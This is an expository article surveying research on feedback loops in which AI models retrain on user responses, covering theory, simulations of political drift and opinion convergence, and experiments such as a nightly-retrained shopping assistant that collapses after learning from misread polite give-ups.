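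Independent errors in the couplings largely cancel when a unit adds up its inputs, but an error in a pattern does not, because the Hebb rule writes it into every coupling that involves the affected unit. The network then stores the corrupted pattern. User feedback is closer to an error in a pattern, since a misleading response enters the training data and can shift many weights in a coordinated way. Making the model larger would not solve that problem.

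### Students of a moving teacher

In a feedback loop, the source of the training data also changes as the model learns. Two papers from 2006 study a student with a changing source. In the first, *Analysis of on-line learning* (Miyoshi and Okada, 2006), a true teacher stays fixed, a moving teacher learns from the true teacher's noisy answers, and a student learns only from the moving teacher. The noise keeps the moving teacher from ever settling. Each of the three is a set of weights in a linear model, so its outputs are numbers instead of yes/no answers.

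The student can become more accurate than the teacher it learns from. In the main example, the moving teacher's long-run overlap with the true teacher is 0.82, which corresponds to isotropic noise with *s* = 0.71. A student with a learning rate of 0.3 reaches an overlap of 0.94 because it changes slowly enough to average out much of the teacher's movement. The student ends up with a lower error than the moving teacher at learning rates below 0.58 and a higher error above that. At a learning rate of 2, its error grows without limit.

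This advantage does not always last. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada studied perceptrons with yes/no outputs and a true teacher whose rule was too complicated for the moving teacher or the student to learn. A slow student's error again fell below the moving teacher's, but eventually returned to the moving teacher's level.

Slow learning also helps in a loop with an independent anchor. If ρ is 0.9 and the developer moves the weights only a tenth of the way to their refitted values each round, the long-run error falls from 7.2 to 2.3 per cent, but halving an existing error takes 69 rounds instead of 7. If ρ is 1, moving more slowly only delays the loss of accuracy.

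In the 2006 models, the student's mistakes never reach the moving teacher, so there is no feedback, and the true teacher keeps pulling the moving teacher back. A follow-up, *On-line Learning of an Unlearnable True Teacher through Mobile Ensemble Teachers* (2008), has several moving teachers, but they also circle a fixed true teacher. An earlier model, in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts* (1998), has no fixed teacher. At each step, the teacher's weights shrink slightly and move randomly, much as a model's weights do in a loop with ρ just below 1. But in the 1998 model the moving weights define the correct answers, and the outside world moves them, not the student.

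Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, did close the loop, using the language model Qwen3-8B. The student learned to match a teacher, which was an earlier copy of itself that was given information about how the student's answers had turned out. The training program periodically replaced the teacher with the current student. When it did so at every step on a set of chemistry questions, the student's responses exceeded 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by step 10, and the run had to stop early. Accuracy after 100 steps was 22.5 per cent with replacement every 2 steps and 75.5 per cent with replacement every 50.

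In a longer run, however, the 50-step schedule collapsed at step 189 and finished with an accuracy of zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to copying the student into the teacher while the student was temporarily drifting, after which the teacher reinforced the same faults. They then replaced the teacher only if the student's rewards had improved and its response lengths were not too uneven. This version made three replacements in 300 steps instead of six, and finished with an accuracy of 80.6 per cent. The experiment involved no users, but it suggests that a developer who retrains rarely can still deploy a bad version, and that the next batch of responses may then reinforce its mistakes.

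### Noise that is stronger in some directions

The formula arctan(*s*)/π assumes that noise and inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Suppose that half of a perceptron's features never appear in its inputs, and that the correct weights are equally large in both halves. Noise with a relative size of 0.1 changes no answers if it affects only the weights of the absent features, but makes 4.5 per cent of answers wrong if it affects only the other weights. If the same noise is spread evenly over all the weights, 3.2 per cent of answers are wrong. The size of the noise alone is therefore not enough to calculate the loss of accuracy.

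In real neural networks, the noise from training is uneven. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most others. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, calculates each small change to the weights from a random batch of examples. The resulting noise is stronger in the sharp directions, where the same movement raises the loss more. This tends to push the weights out of sharply curved regions and into flatter ones, where later noise raises the loss less, but Huang and Deng note that the tendency can reverse if the errors in the training labels are uneven. Errors in user feedback could easily be uneven, for example if they come mostly from people interested in one subject.

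The sampling noise from a full refit has nearly the opposite pattern. It is largest in the directions that the responses constrain least, where errors affect the model's current outputs least.

Overlap can also be misleading in a network with several layers. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, reorders many weights but leaves every output the same, so two networks can have very different weights and give identical answers. To measure how much accuracy a deep network has lost, a developer should compare its answers on fixed inputs with reliable independent data. The inputs need to include rare cases, because errors in weights that hardly matter today can cause wrong answers when users start asking about something new.

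## Checking whether user responses are random or push the weights one way

A bias that many users share does not average out the way random errors do, so a developer needs to check how much of the weights' movement is random before relying on formulas for random noise. One way is to break the link between each model and its own users, rerun the loop, and measure how much the weights still move.

### Political sorting among AI models

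*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study whether chatbots could drift apart politically. The worry is that Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots, each chatbot learns from its own users, and the growing differences affect which chatbot people choose next.

People seem to sort themselves by party to some extent when choosing an AI system. In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and later picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the paid one.

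Törnberg and colleagues tested whether different audiences change a model by training pairs of identical language models on feedback from simulated users, whose preferences came from American opinion surveys. In each pair, one copy had an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and the other had the reverse. Both copies then answered 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly. Averaged over five runs, the copies chose different answers on 40.9 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B.

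Some of these differences could be random, since two copies can end up different even if they learn from the same kind of audience. Their direction is better evidence, because for each of the three models, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that leaned further towards Democratic opinion in all five runs. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening for a given model would be 1 in 32.

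An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gives a rough idea of how large the random part is. The researchers gradually replaced each copy's own audience with people drawn from the whole survey population.

| Feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

In the last row, the copies learned from separate random samples of the same population. They differed on 6 of the 160 questions, probably by chance, compared with 51 when they had separate audiences. These figures are approximate because the researchers ran each condition only once.

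### Simulating the whole loop

The training experiments cover only one round, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated many rounds with 5,000 users and four AI models. Each user has a fixed political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), usually near −0.4 or 0.4. The models start close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Each of the 100 steps has three parts.

1. Each user picks a model, with a preference for politically similar ones. The chance of picking a model is proportional to exp(−*a* × distance), where *a* is the user's sensitivity to political fit. In the main runs, *a* is 4.
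2. Each user gives feedback equal to their own position plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Each model moves 5 per cent of the way towards the average feedback from its own users. It also moves towards a shared neutral baseline, by 1 per cent of its distance from 0.

The models spread apart if each model's users are, on average, more extreme than the model. Suppose one model is at 0.1 and the average of all four is 0. With a sensitivity of 4, the model's average user is at about 0.16, so feedback moves the model further right. With a sensitivity of 2, the average user is at about 0.08, so feedback moves it back towards the centre.

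The researchers compared the main runs with three variations. The rates of change in this table follow from the simulation's equations when the differences between models are small.

| Run | What changes | Differences between models, per step | Result of the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Nothing | Grow by 2.2% | The models spread apart |
| Shuffled | Feedback is reassigned at random among users before the models update | Shrink by 6%, leaving a little random scatter | Almost no divergence |
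| Pooled | Every model moves towards the average feedback of all users | Shrink by 6% | Almost no divergence |
| Stronger baseline | The pull towards 0 rises from 1% to 5% | Shrink by 1.8% | Less divergence |

In a further variation, the models diverged more because users tended to return to the model they had used before, as 71 per cent of people did in the companion experiment.

The main runs use a sensitivity near the top of the plausible range. At the same settings, differences shrink if the sensitivity is below about 2.9. The companion experiment is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 1 to 4, depending on how large a political difference people perceived between the systems. The learning speed is also uncertain. The training experiments imply that a model moves between 1.7 and 7 per cent of the way towards its users' feedback per step. At 1.7 per cent, the differences would grow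 by only about 0.1 per cent a step, even with a sensitivity of 4.

Törnberg and colleagues conclude that fragmentation is possible but not inevitable. They chose the 90/10 audiences as a stress test, and no experiment has yet shown that people would notice how the trained copies differ and switch models as a result.

### Why shuffling isolates the systematic part

Shuffling doesn't change how many users each model has or the overall collection of feedback, so the random error in each model's average stays about the same. But each model now receives a random sample of everyone's feedback, so its expected feedback is the same as every other model's. If a difference between models appears in the main run and disappears after shuffling, it came from the models having different audiences.

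The scatter between models that remains after shuffling is an estimate of the noise. In the simulation, where each model has about 1,250 users, this scatter has a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is far smaller than the initial 0.075, so sampling noise could not have produced the divergence in the main runs.

A developer can apply the same idea to real records. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users, and 62 per cent of one chatbot's users but 55 per cent of the other's approve of a certain kind of answer. The developer pools all 2,000 users, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000, and records the difference in approval. After many repetitions, the differences have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. A gap as large as the real 7 points appears only once or twice in 1,000 shuffles, so the two audiences almost certainly differ. To learn whether this difference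 affects the weights, the developer also has to retrain on some of the shuffled groups, which takes much more computation.

The test misses any leaning that both audiences share. If everyone gives higher ratings to flattering answers, both chatbots will become more flattering whether or not the developer shuffles the ratings. Only a comparison with independent data can reveal such a leaning.

A developer who tests only neutral prompts could also miss changes that depend on who is asking. In an exploratory experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of each model on a balanced audience but told it each user's party. The Mistral model then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24 per cent of new questions, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the smaller Qwen model.

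### When measured errors shrink to nothing

A loop can also leave traces in a model's prediction errors. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems* treats retraining as a rule that turns one round's distribution of errors into the next. The density *f*ₜ(*x*) describes how common an error of size *x* is in round *t*. For a single predicted number, the main theorem requires a fixed curve *g* with a finite area under it, and a series of numbers ψₜ (psi), such that in every round

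*f*ₜ(*x*) ≤ ψₜ × |*g*(ψₜ*x*)|

Increasing ψ makes the curve on the right narrower and taller without changing its area. If ψₜ grows without limit, the density of the errors concentrates at zero, and their variance falls at least as fast as 1/ψₜ². If ψₜ approaches zero, the errors spread out indefinitely.

Simulations with made-up data and linear models produced both outcomes. The errors shrank towards zero when every user followed the prediction exactly, but kept spreading when every user followed it very loosely. They hardly changed when only one user in ten followed it.

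A short calculation explains these results. Suppose a share *p* of users follow the prediction, and their responses vary around it with *s* times the variance of the current errors. The other users respond independently, with variance *v*. If the model is right on average and each round uses only new data, then

next error variance = *ps* × present error variance + (1 − *p*) × *v*

The variance falls to zero when *p* = 1 and *s* = 0, triples every round when *p* = 1 and *s* = 3, and settles at 99 per cent of *v* when *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.9.

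A vanishing error can therefore be a warning that users are following the model's predictions. Suppose that house prices on a street vary by about $15,000 for reasons missing from the model's data, such as the state of the kitchen. No model can predict independent sales more closely than that from the same data. If the measured error falls to $5,000, its variance is a ninth of what independent sales would produce. If sellers who follow the estimate copy it exactly, and the estimate is right on average, then about eight in nine sellers must be following it.

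The error can fall without a loop, for example because the developer added better data or the market became calmer. The distribution of the errors can provide another clue. In the simulations, the errors were normally distributed at first but soon weren't, possibly because they had become a mixture of errors from users who followed the prediction and users who didn't.

The height of the density at zero is a convenient estimate of ψₜ. If the errors keep the same shape and the loop works the same way in every round, the logarithm of this height forms a straight line when plotted against the round number. A bend in the line suggests that the loop has changed. In one set of simulations, the line bent when the share of reused predictions in the data stopped rising. However, the theorem does not show how to find *g* in a real system, and the paper does not apply the method to real users.

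### Why unbiased noise does not stop a loop

Even if the errors in users' responses average out to zero, the responses can still push a model one way. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) show this in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* with a model of a user whose interests change. The user's interest in an item is a positive or negative number. The higher it is, the more likely the user is to click when the recommender shows the item. Each click raises the interest by a small random amount, 0.005 on average, and each failure to click lowers it by the same amount.

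At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73 per cent of the time, so interest rises by about 0.0023 per showing on average. If we add random noise, drawn uniformly from −3 to 3, to the interest before each decision, the user clicks 65 per cent of the time and interest rises by about 0.0015. With noise between −10 and 10, it rises by about 0.0005. The noise slows the rise but does not reverse it, because the user still clicks more often than not.

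Khritankov and Pilkevich prove that interest grows without limit, however large the noise, if the recommender keeps showing the same items. In simulations of 2,000 steps, interests grew under all four ways of choosing items that they tried, though much more slowly when the recommender chose items at random.

Occasional resets keep the loop from increasing a user's interest without limit. A reset can happen when people lose interest in something or when something outside the system catches their attention. If each step has a probability *q* of completely resetting the user's interest to a fresh starting value, the loop can add at most about 0.005 × (1/*q* − 1) to the average interest. This is about 0.5 for one reset in 100 steps and about 5 for one in 1,000. Like independent data, resets remove a fraction of the accumulated change, whatever caused it. The limit matched simulations well when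 resets were frequent, but Khritankov and Pilkevich had no data on how often real users lose interest.

### Chance beginnings and small biases

Earlier simulations had shown that a loop can turn chance events into lasting differences. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) simulated a recommender with 4,000 users and 200 items. The recommender started with data on a random 0.1 per cent of the possible user-item pairs. At each step, it showed every user one item they hadn't seen, recorded whether they chose it, and retrained.

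When the recommender always showed each user the item it rated highest for them, an item's popularity varied widely between runs with the same settings. An item that did well in the initial sample got more exposure, while the recommender collected little information about the others. Each run also used new user preferences, but keeping them the same made no significant difference.

Showing some items at random made popularity much more consistent between runs. It also made the recommender more accurate, and users chose more of the items they saw. As with resets, randomness from outside the loop helped to control it.

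These results complicate the distinction between random and systematic movement. Within one run, the push towards a popular item is persistent, and a shuffling test might detect it, but in another run chance could have favoured a different item. Similarly, in the political simulation, the models' random initial positions had a correlation of 0.974 with their final ones. To find out whether the direction of a drift was due to chance, a developer has to restart the loop from different initial data.

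Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied real people, with 1,401 participants across several experiments. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. This is a small effect, with Cohen's *d* of 0.34. (Cohen's *d* measures an effect in standard deviations.)

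The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it labelled 65 per cent of new groups of faces "more sad". New participants then judged faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before they encountered the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose to 56.3 per cent, a large effect (*d* = 0.84), and reached 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials.

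When people took the place of the network, they did not amplify the bias. Participants who learned from the original answers chose "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the original 53 per cent. A further group also did not become more biased after seeing these participants' answers.

The network seems to have amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot trained it again on correct answers, changing just enough of them to make 53 per cent "more sad", and its bias matched the 3 percentage points in the data. But when they trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces give no clue to the answer, the best strategy is always to choose the more common answer, which is right 53 per cent of the time. Random noise in responses can therefore turn a small shared bias into a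 very large one if the model always gives the most likely answer instead of reproducing the proportions in its data.

The bias roughly doubled, from 3 to 6 points, over one pass from people to the network and back to people. This first experiment did not include a second network trained on the new answers, so it does not show whether the bias would have kept growing. People can also correct themselves to some extent. The original participants' bias fell without the network, from 6.7 points in the first block of trials to 1.9 in the later ones.

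### Users who influence one another

The shuffling test treats users as independent, but people talk to each other. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) combines a standard model of how opinions spread between friends with performative prediction. Each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, the platform shows them a prediction of their opinion, and they move a fraction β of the way from their innate opinion to that prediction. They then discuss the topic with their friends, and the platform uses the resulting opinions as its next predictions.

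Suppose two friends have innate opinions of 0 and 1. During each discussion, they give equal weight to their friend's opinion and to the one they brought to the discussion. Without a platform, they end up at 0.33 and 0.67. With one, the long-run gap between them depends on β:

| Influence of the predictions, β | Gap between the friends' opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
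| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 |

The platform doesn't favour either opinion, and the average stays at 0.5. But its predictions include the effect of the last discussion, so each new discussion starts with the friends closer together. At the stable point, the predictions match the friends' opinions exactly. A developer who looked only at prediction error would think the model was perfect, even if it had removed nearly all the disagreement.

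Wu and colleagues prove that opinions approach full agreement as β approaches 1 in any connected network, if everyone gives some weight both to their friends and to their own starting opinion. The platform can also influence people who ignore their friends. If it has no data on someone, it may predict that they hold the average opinion of everyone else, and they may then move towards that average.

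The researchers also simulated the process on 2,163 connected members of Pokec, a social network. They estimated the members' opinions about smoking from their profiles and set β at around 0.9 for most of them. After 30 rounds of retraining, almost all the variation in opinions had disappeared under each of four prediction methods. The network and initial opinions came from real data, but the influence was simulated, so the result does not show that platforms make real people agree.

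Friendships also affect the shuffling test. Suppose each chatbot's 1,000 users consist of 20 groups of 50 friends, and everyone in a group gives the same answer. Each chatbot then has only 20 independent responses. The chance difference in approval between the chatbots has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a gap of 7 points could easily arise by chance. Shuffling individuals would split up the groups and misleadingly put the standard deviation at 2.2 points. The developer should instead shuffle whole groups and, for the same reason, keep all of one person's messages together.

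### The dominant eigenvalue of a network

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, analyse whether errors die out when people pass them on to each other and an AI system retrains on the result. Whether they do depends on the network's dominant eigenvalue, and a network of two people is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose Ann gives 80 per cent of her attention to her own information and 20 per cent to Ben's, while Ben gives 60 per cent to his own and 40 per cent to Ann's. In each round, a person's new error is the average of both people's errors, weighted by that person's attention, then multiplied by 1.2 because people exaggerate. Ann starts with an error of 1 and Ben with none.

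| Round | Ann's error | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.08 |

An eigenvector is a pattern of errors that keeps its proportions from one round to the next, and its eigenvalue is the number that multiplies it each round. If Ann and Ben have equal errors, averaging does not change them and exaggeration multiplies them by 1.2, so equal errors are an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.2. A second eigenvector, in which Ben's error is twice as large as Ann's and in the opposite direction, has eigenvalue 0.48.

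Any set of errors is a mixture of these two patterns. After a few rounds, little remains of the pattern that shrinks, and both errors grow by about 20 per cent a round. The largest eigenvalue, here 1.2, is called the dominant eigenvalue. A larger network behaves the same way if each person's attention adds up to 100 per cent, information can eventually travel between any two people, and errors don't just alternate between separate groups. Its dominant eigenvalue equals the exaggeration factor, which Bos and Bosi call α, however many people it contains.

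This allows them to replace the whole network with one number, the average error, when they add the AI system:

next human error = *m* × human error + *b* × AI error

next AI error = γ × AI error + (1 − γ) × human error

Here γ is the share of old data in each retraining. The number *m* is α times the share of information that comes from people times the share of errors that survive checking. The number *b* is the share of information that comes from AI times the share of errors that survive checking times the share that regulators or developers fail to filter out.

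The dominant eigenvalue of these two equations is the amplification factor of the whole loop and corresponds to ρ. Errors die out only if it is below 1. If it is exactly 1, some pattern of errors stays constant. The human and AI errors must then be equal by the second equation, and *m* + *b* must equal 1 by the first. The loop is therefore stable when *m* + *b* is below 1.

For example, suppose 30 per cent of information comes from AI, checking removes 20 per cent of errors and there is no filter. If α is 1.2, *m* is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.672 and *b* is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. They add up to 0.912, so errors die out. If α is 1.4, the sum is 1.024 and errors grow, but filtering out slightly more than 10 per cent of the AI's errors would stop the growth.

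The share of old data affects only how quickly errors change. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1.2, the amplification factor is 0.978, so errors take about 32 rounds to halve.

The danger in this model comes from exaggeration. If α is 1 or less, *m* + *b* is below 1 as long as checking removes some errors, even if nearly all information comes from AI. Bos and Bosi's results are purely theoretical, and they do not estimate α from data.

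Other features of the network affect how errors spread without changing the threshold. If people mostly listen to others like themselves, differences between groups take longer to fade, so an error can persist in one community for many rounds. People who get more attention have more influence on the long-run errors. If Ben had started with the error instead of Ann, the long-run errors would have been half as large.

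The equations also leave out one way errors can cancel. Bos and Bosi measure how far each person's beliefs are from the truth, but not in which direction. If half the population overestimates a risk and the other half underestimates it equally, an AI system that learns from everyone's average estimate could be almost exactly right. In their model, the system would still take in the full average size of the errors. The model therefore suits widely shared errors better than random ones, for which it probably overstates the danger.

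## What happened when language models learned from user feedback

A few misread reactions on the first day can determine whether a language model that learns from its users improves or fails. Kongsilp (2026) found this in *Learning through Discernment*, using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that served simulated users as a shopping assistant by day and was retrained every night.

### A shopping assistant that retrained every night

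The assistant worked in a 1,000-product version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day it received 30 requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. It could search and click, and an attempt ended when it bought something or after 15 steps. The user then reacted in words, and a judge decided whether the assistant should learn from the attempt. Overnight, the training program adjusted a small set of added weights to make the accepted attempts more likely, without changing the original weights. Each morning the assistant took a test of 50 requests it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched them. Its score started at about 13.

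Kongsilp first compared judges using simple users, who usually reacted with one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Clear praise from the user, never misread | 42 |
| Separate reader | A second model's reading of the user's reaction | 40 |
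| Self-judgement | The assistant's review of its own attempt | 27 |
| Self-judgement with reactions | The same review, plus the user's words | 23 |
| No training | None | 14 |

The separate reader's score comes from a second experiment with the same kind of users. The differences may not be due only to the choice of judge, because with every judge except perfect labels, the assistant also got a second try at requests it seemed to have failed.

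Self-judgement worked at first. The runs that used it without users' reactions averaged 55 after a week, but by day 14 every self-judging run had fallen below its own day-7 score. Five runs that used self-judgement with reactions continued for a year and ended with an average of 5. A run with perfect labels stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards. Because every self-judging run declined, drift explains the results better than chance does.

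Kongsilp then made the users more realistic. When the assistant bought nothing, about half of them politely gave up, 30 per cent repeated the request and 20 per cent stayed silent. Even when it bought exactly the right product, only about 60 per cent praised or accepted the purchase. Each user also had a randomly chosen personality, such as chatty or blunt, which altered these proportions. The judge was an improved separate reader, trained on 47,800 reactions from conversations unrelated to shopping.

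Five runs used this reader. Two reached scores of 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the average of 62 with perfect labels. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had learned from between one and three failed attempts that ended with the user politely giving up. The shopper who wanted loafers, for instance, got nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the reader gave this attempt the top score.

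### How one bad night could last

The assistants in all five runs began with the same weights. They differed in the requests they received, how their users happened to react and which actions they happened to try. A small random difference on the first day therefore seems to have separated the runs.

Further experiments support this. Kongsilp ran 20 assistants in total with some version of the separate reader. Seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

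One failed attempt could do so much damage because the first night's training used at most six attempts in these runs. In the experiment with five runs, each step also counted as a separate training example, so a 15-step failure supplied as many examples as five three-step purchases. Kongsilp later counted each attempt only once and waited for five accepted attempts before training, but two runs in five still collapsed.

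The loop then kept the assistant from recovering. An assistant that buys nothing has no successes to learn from, and at 30 requests a day, about 15 end with the user politely giving up. In a sample of such give-ups and polite complaints, the reader mistook 15.8 per cent for success. At that rate, the assistant would learn from about two more failures each day as if they were successes.

A loop with two stable end states can behave this way. In the earlier example of a film chatbot, suppose each user asks three times and reports the majority answer. With very many users, if the chance of a yes is *p*, the next chance is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This rule leaves *p* unchanged at 0, 0.5 and 1, but any small movement away from 0.5 grows. From 0.55, *p* passes 0.9 after six rounds, and from 0.45 it falls below 0.1 in the same time. Near 1, the same rule reduces errors, taking *p* from 0.95 to 0.993 in one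 round.

The five shopping runs had an average score of 22.5 and a standard deviation of 30.8, but none finished near 22.5. The formula for the long-run variance of the weights would badly misdescribe such a loop, because it describes scatter around a single stable point.

The experiment only partly fits a model of random perturbations. Chance determined whether a run took in a bad example on the first night, but the reader's mistakes consistently pushed towards accepting failure. If each assistant had served 3,000 shoppers a day instead of 30, nearly every run would have taken in some polite give-ups, in similar proportions, and the runs would probably have ended alike, whether well or badly. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, says it produces a new version of its model every five hours from billions of tokens of user interactions. At that scale, a handful of misread reactions should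 matter much less, but a consistent bias would still matter.

The low state also lasted longer than the high one. Kongsilp built another reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 on day 60, even though at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. The fifth collapsed after one misread give-up on the first night and stayed at 0 for all 60 days. Kongsilp does not know why the four runs declined. The two successful runs with the earlier reader lasted only 14 days, so they might also have declined if they had continued.

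The skill was unusually simple. Before training, the assistant bought something on only 19 per cent of the test requests. After training with perfect labels, it did so on 99 per cent, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. It had mainly learned to press the "Buy Now" button. The assistants that collapsed had learned not to press it. A habit like this can switch on or off after a few examples, whereas a broader skill might change more gradually.

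Chance mattered less in a final experiment with customer-service tasks. The simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order, so they often thanked it sincerely after a failure. Four fifths of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Success rates fell in all three runs with a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, from an average of 23 per cent to 4 per cent in 30 days. The reader had interpreted the customers' words correctly, so a more accurate reader would not have helped.

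### Retraining on the outputs that users choose

When a model retrains on unselected samples of its own output, only chance determines which outputs stay in the training data. When users choose between outputs, their choices also systematically bias what stays. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) analyses a loop of this kind in which people have different preferences. Each round has three steps.

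1. The model generates *K* candidate outputs.
2. A user picks one. The chance of picking an output is proportional to its utility, exp(*r* + ε), where *r* is a reward that reflects shared preferences and ε varies between people and occasions.
3. The developer fits the next model to a mixture. A share α comes from a fixed reference, such as real data or the original model's outputs, and the rest consists of the chosen outputs.

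The theory assumes unlimited data in each round, so it has drift but no diffusion. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four cases. Unlimited candidates are impossible in practice, but assuming them makes the equations easier to solve.

| Share of reference data | Candidates per choice | Where retraining leads | Effect of a small error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Limited | Only the outputs with the highest average utility remain | Can change the result completely |
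| None | Unlimited | Only the outputs with the highest average utility remain | Can change the result completely |
| α | Limited | One stable point, if α is greater than 1 − 1/*K* | At most proportional to the error |
| α | Unlimited | One stable point, if α is large enough | Approaches zero as the error does |

Suppose a chatbot initially gives equal numbers of frank and flattering answers, with unlimited candidates and no reference data. If frank answers have 1 per cent more utility on average, each round multiplies the odds of a frank answer by 1.01. After 500 rounds, frank answers outnumber flattering ones by about 145 to 1, and flattering answers eventually disappear. Now suppose the recorded rewards understate the utility of frank answers by 1 per cent and overstate that of flattering answers by 1 per cent. Flattering answers then appear about 1 per cent more useful, and frank answers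 disappear instead.

Reference data greatly reduces the effect of this error. If a tenth of the training data in each round comes from a reference that is half frank and half flattering, the chatbot settles at 52.2 per cent frank answers with the correct rewards and 47.8 per cent with the wrong ones.

In this mixture, the average training example descends from the reference data through about nine rounds of selection. If each round gives a 1 per cent advantage, nine rounds multiply the odds by only about 1.09. Without reference data, the advantage compounds for as long as the loop runs.

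When users choose from a limited number of candidate outputs, the known guarantee that retraining settles requires much more reference data. It must make up over half of the data with two candidates and over three quarters with four. With two candidates and 75 per cent reference data, a reward error of up to 0.1 changes the probability of any kind of output by at most 2.5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues do not establish whether retraining also settles with smaller shares of reference data.

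Variety can disappear even when tastes differ. Suppose 60 per cent of judgements give answer A a utility of 2 and answer B a utility of 1, and the other 40 per cent do the reverse. The average utility is then 1.6 for A and 1.4 for B. With unlimited candidates and no reference data, A eventually displaces B.

The reward errors in this theory are the same every round, unlike sampling noise, but random errors can still hide their effect for some time. If each round changed the odds systematically by 1 per cent and randomly by about 10 per cent, the systematic change would be hard to notice at first. But the random changes would accumulate more slowly, as in a random walk. The total systematic change would be about equal to the total random change after 100 rounds, and ten times as large after 10,000.

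### Beliefs that pass between users and chatbots

A feedback loop can also make random errors permanent when people and chatbots treat each other's beliefs as new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines "lock-in" as a belief becoming dominant and very hard to change.

In one mathematical model, a chatbot and a group of users estimate the same unknown number. Every round, the chatbot and each user make a new measurement with random error. The chatbot combines its own measurements with the users' beliefs, and each user combines the chatbot's answer with their own measurements. But the chatbot's answer already includes what the user believed earlier, so the group counts the same evidence repeatedly.

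The outcome depends on the product of the number of users, the chatbot's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the chatbot. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Everyone's belief approaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, but the group becomes confident in a false value if it is more than 1. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when both trust values are only 0.1, although people may trust a source less when it draws on a larger crowd.

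Above the threshold, repeated counting makes confidence grow exponentially, while new measurements add only a constant amount of evidence per round. The earliest measurements, including their random errors, therefore dominate. In all 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value. The measurements were unbiased, so chance alone determined whether that value was too high or too low. Of the work on language models and their users described here, this theory comes closest to describing a purely random perturbation that a loop makes permanent.

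Qiu and colleagues also simulated conversations in which the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people then updated their opinions.

On all four topics, opinions became much less varied and ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Simple averaging would have left it near 0.5, so the language model must have either favoured one side or exaggerated a small majority. The model's weights didn't change in these simulations, so they show how opinions could spread through a shared model, but not what retraining would do.

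### Variety in users' messages

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. By their main measure, messages are more diverse if two randomly chosen concepts tend to be further apart on the tree. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

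Over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, it fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot. In an exploratory analysis, diversity tended to fall with greater use among the most active users but to rise among less active ones.

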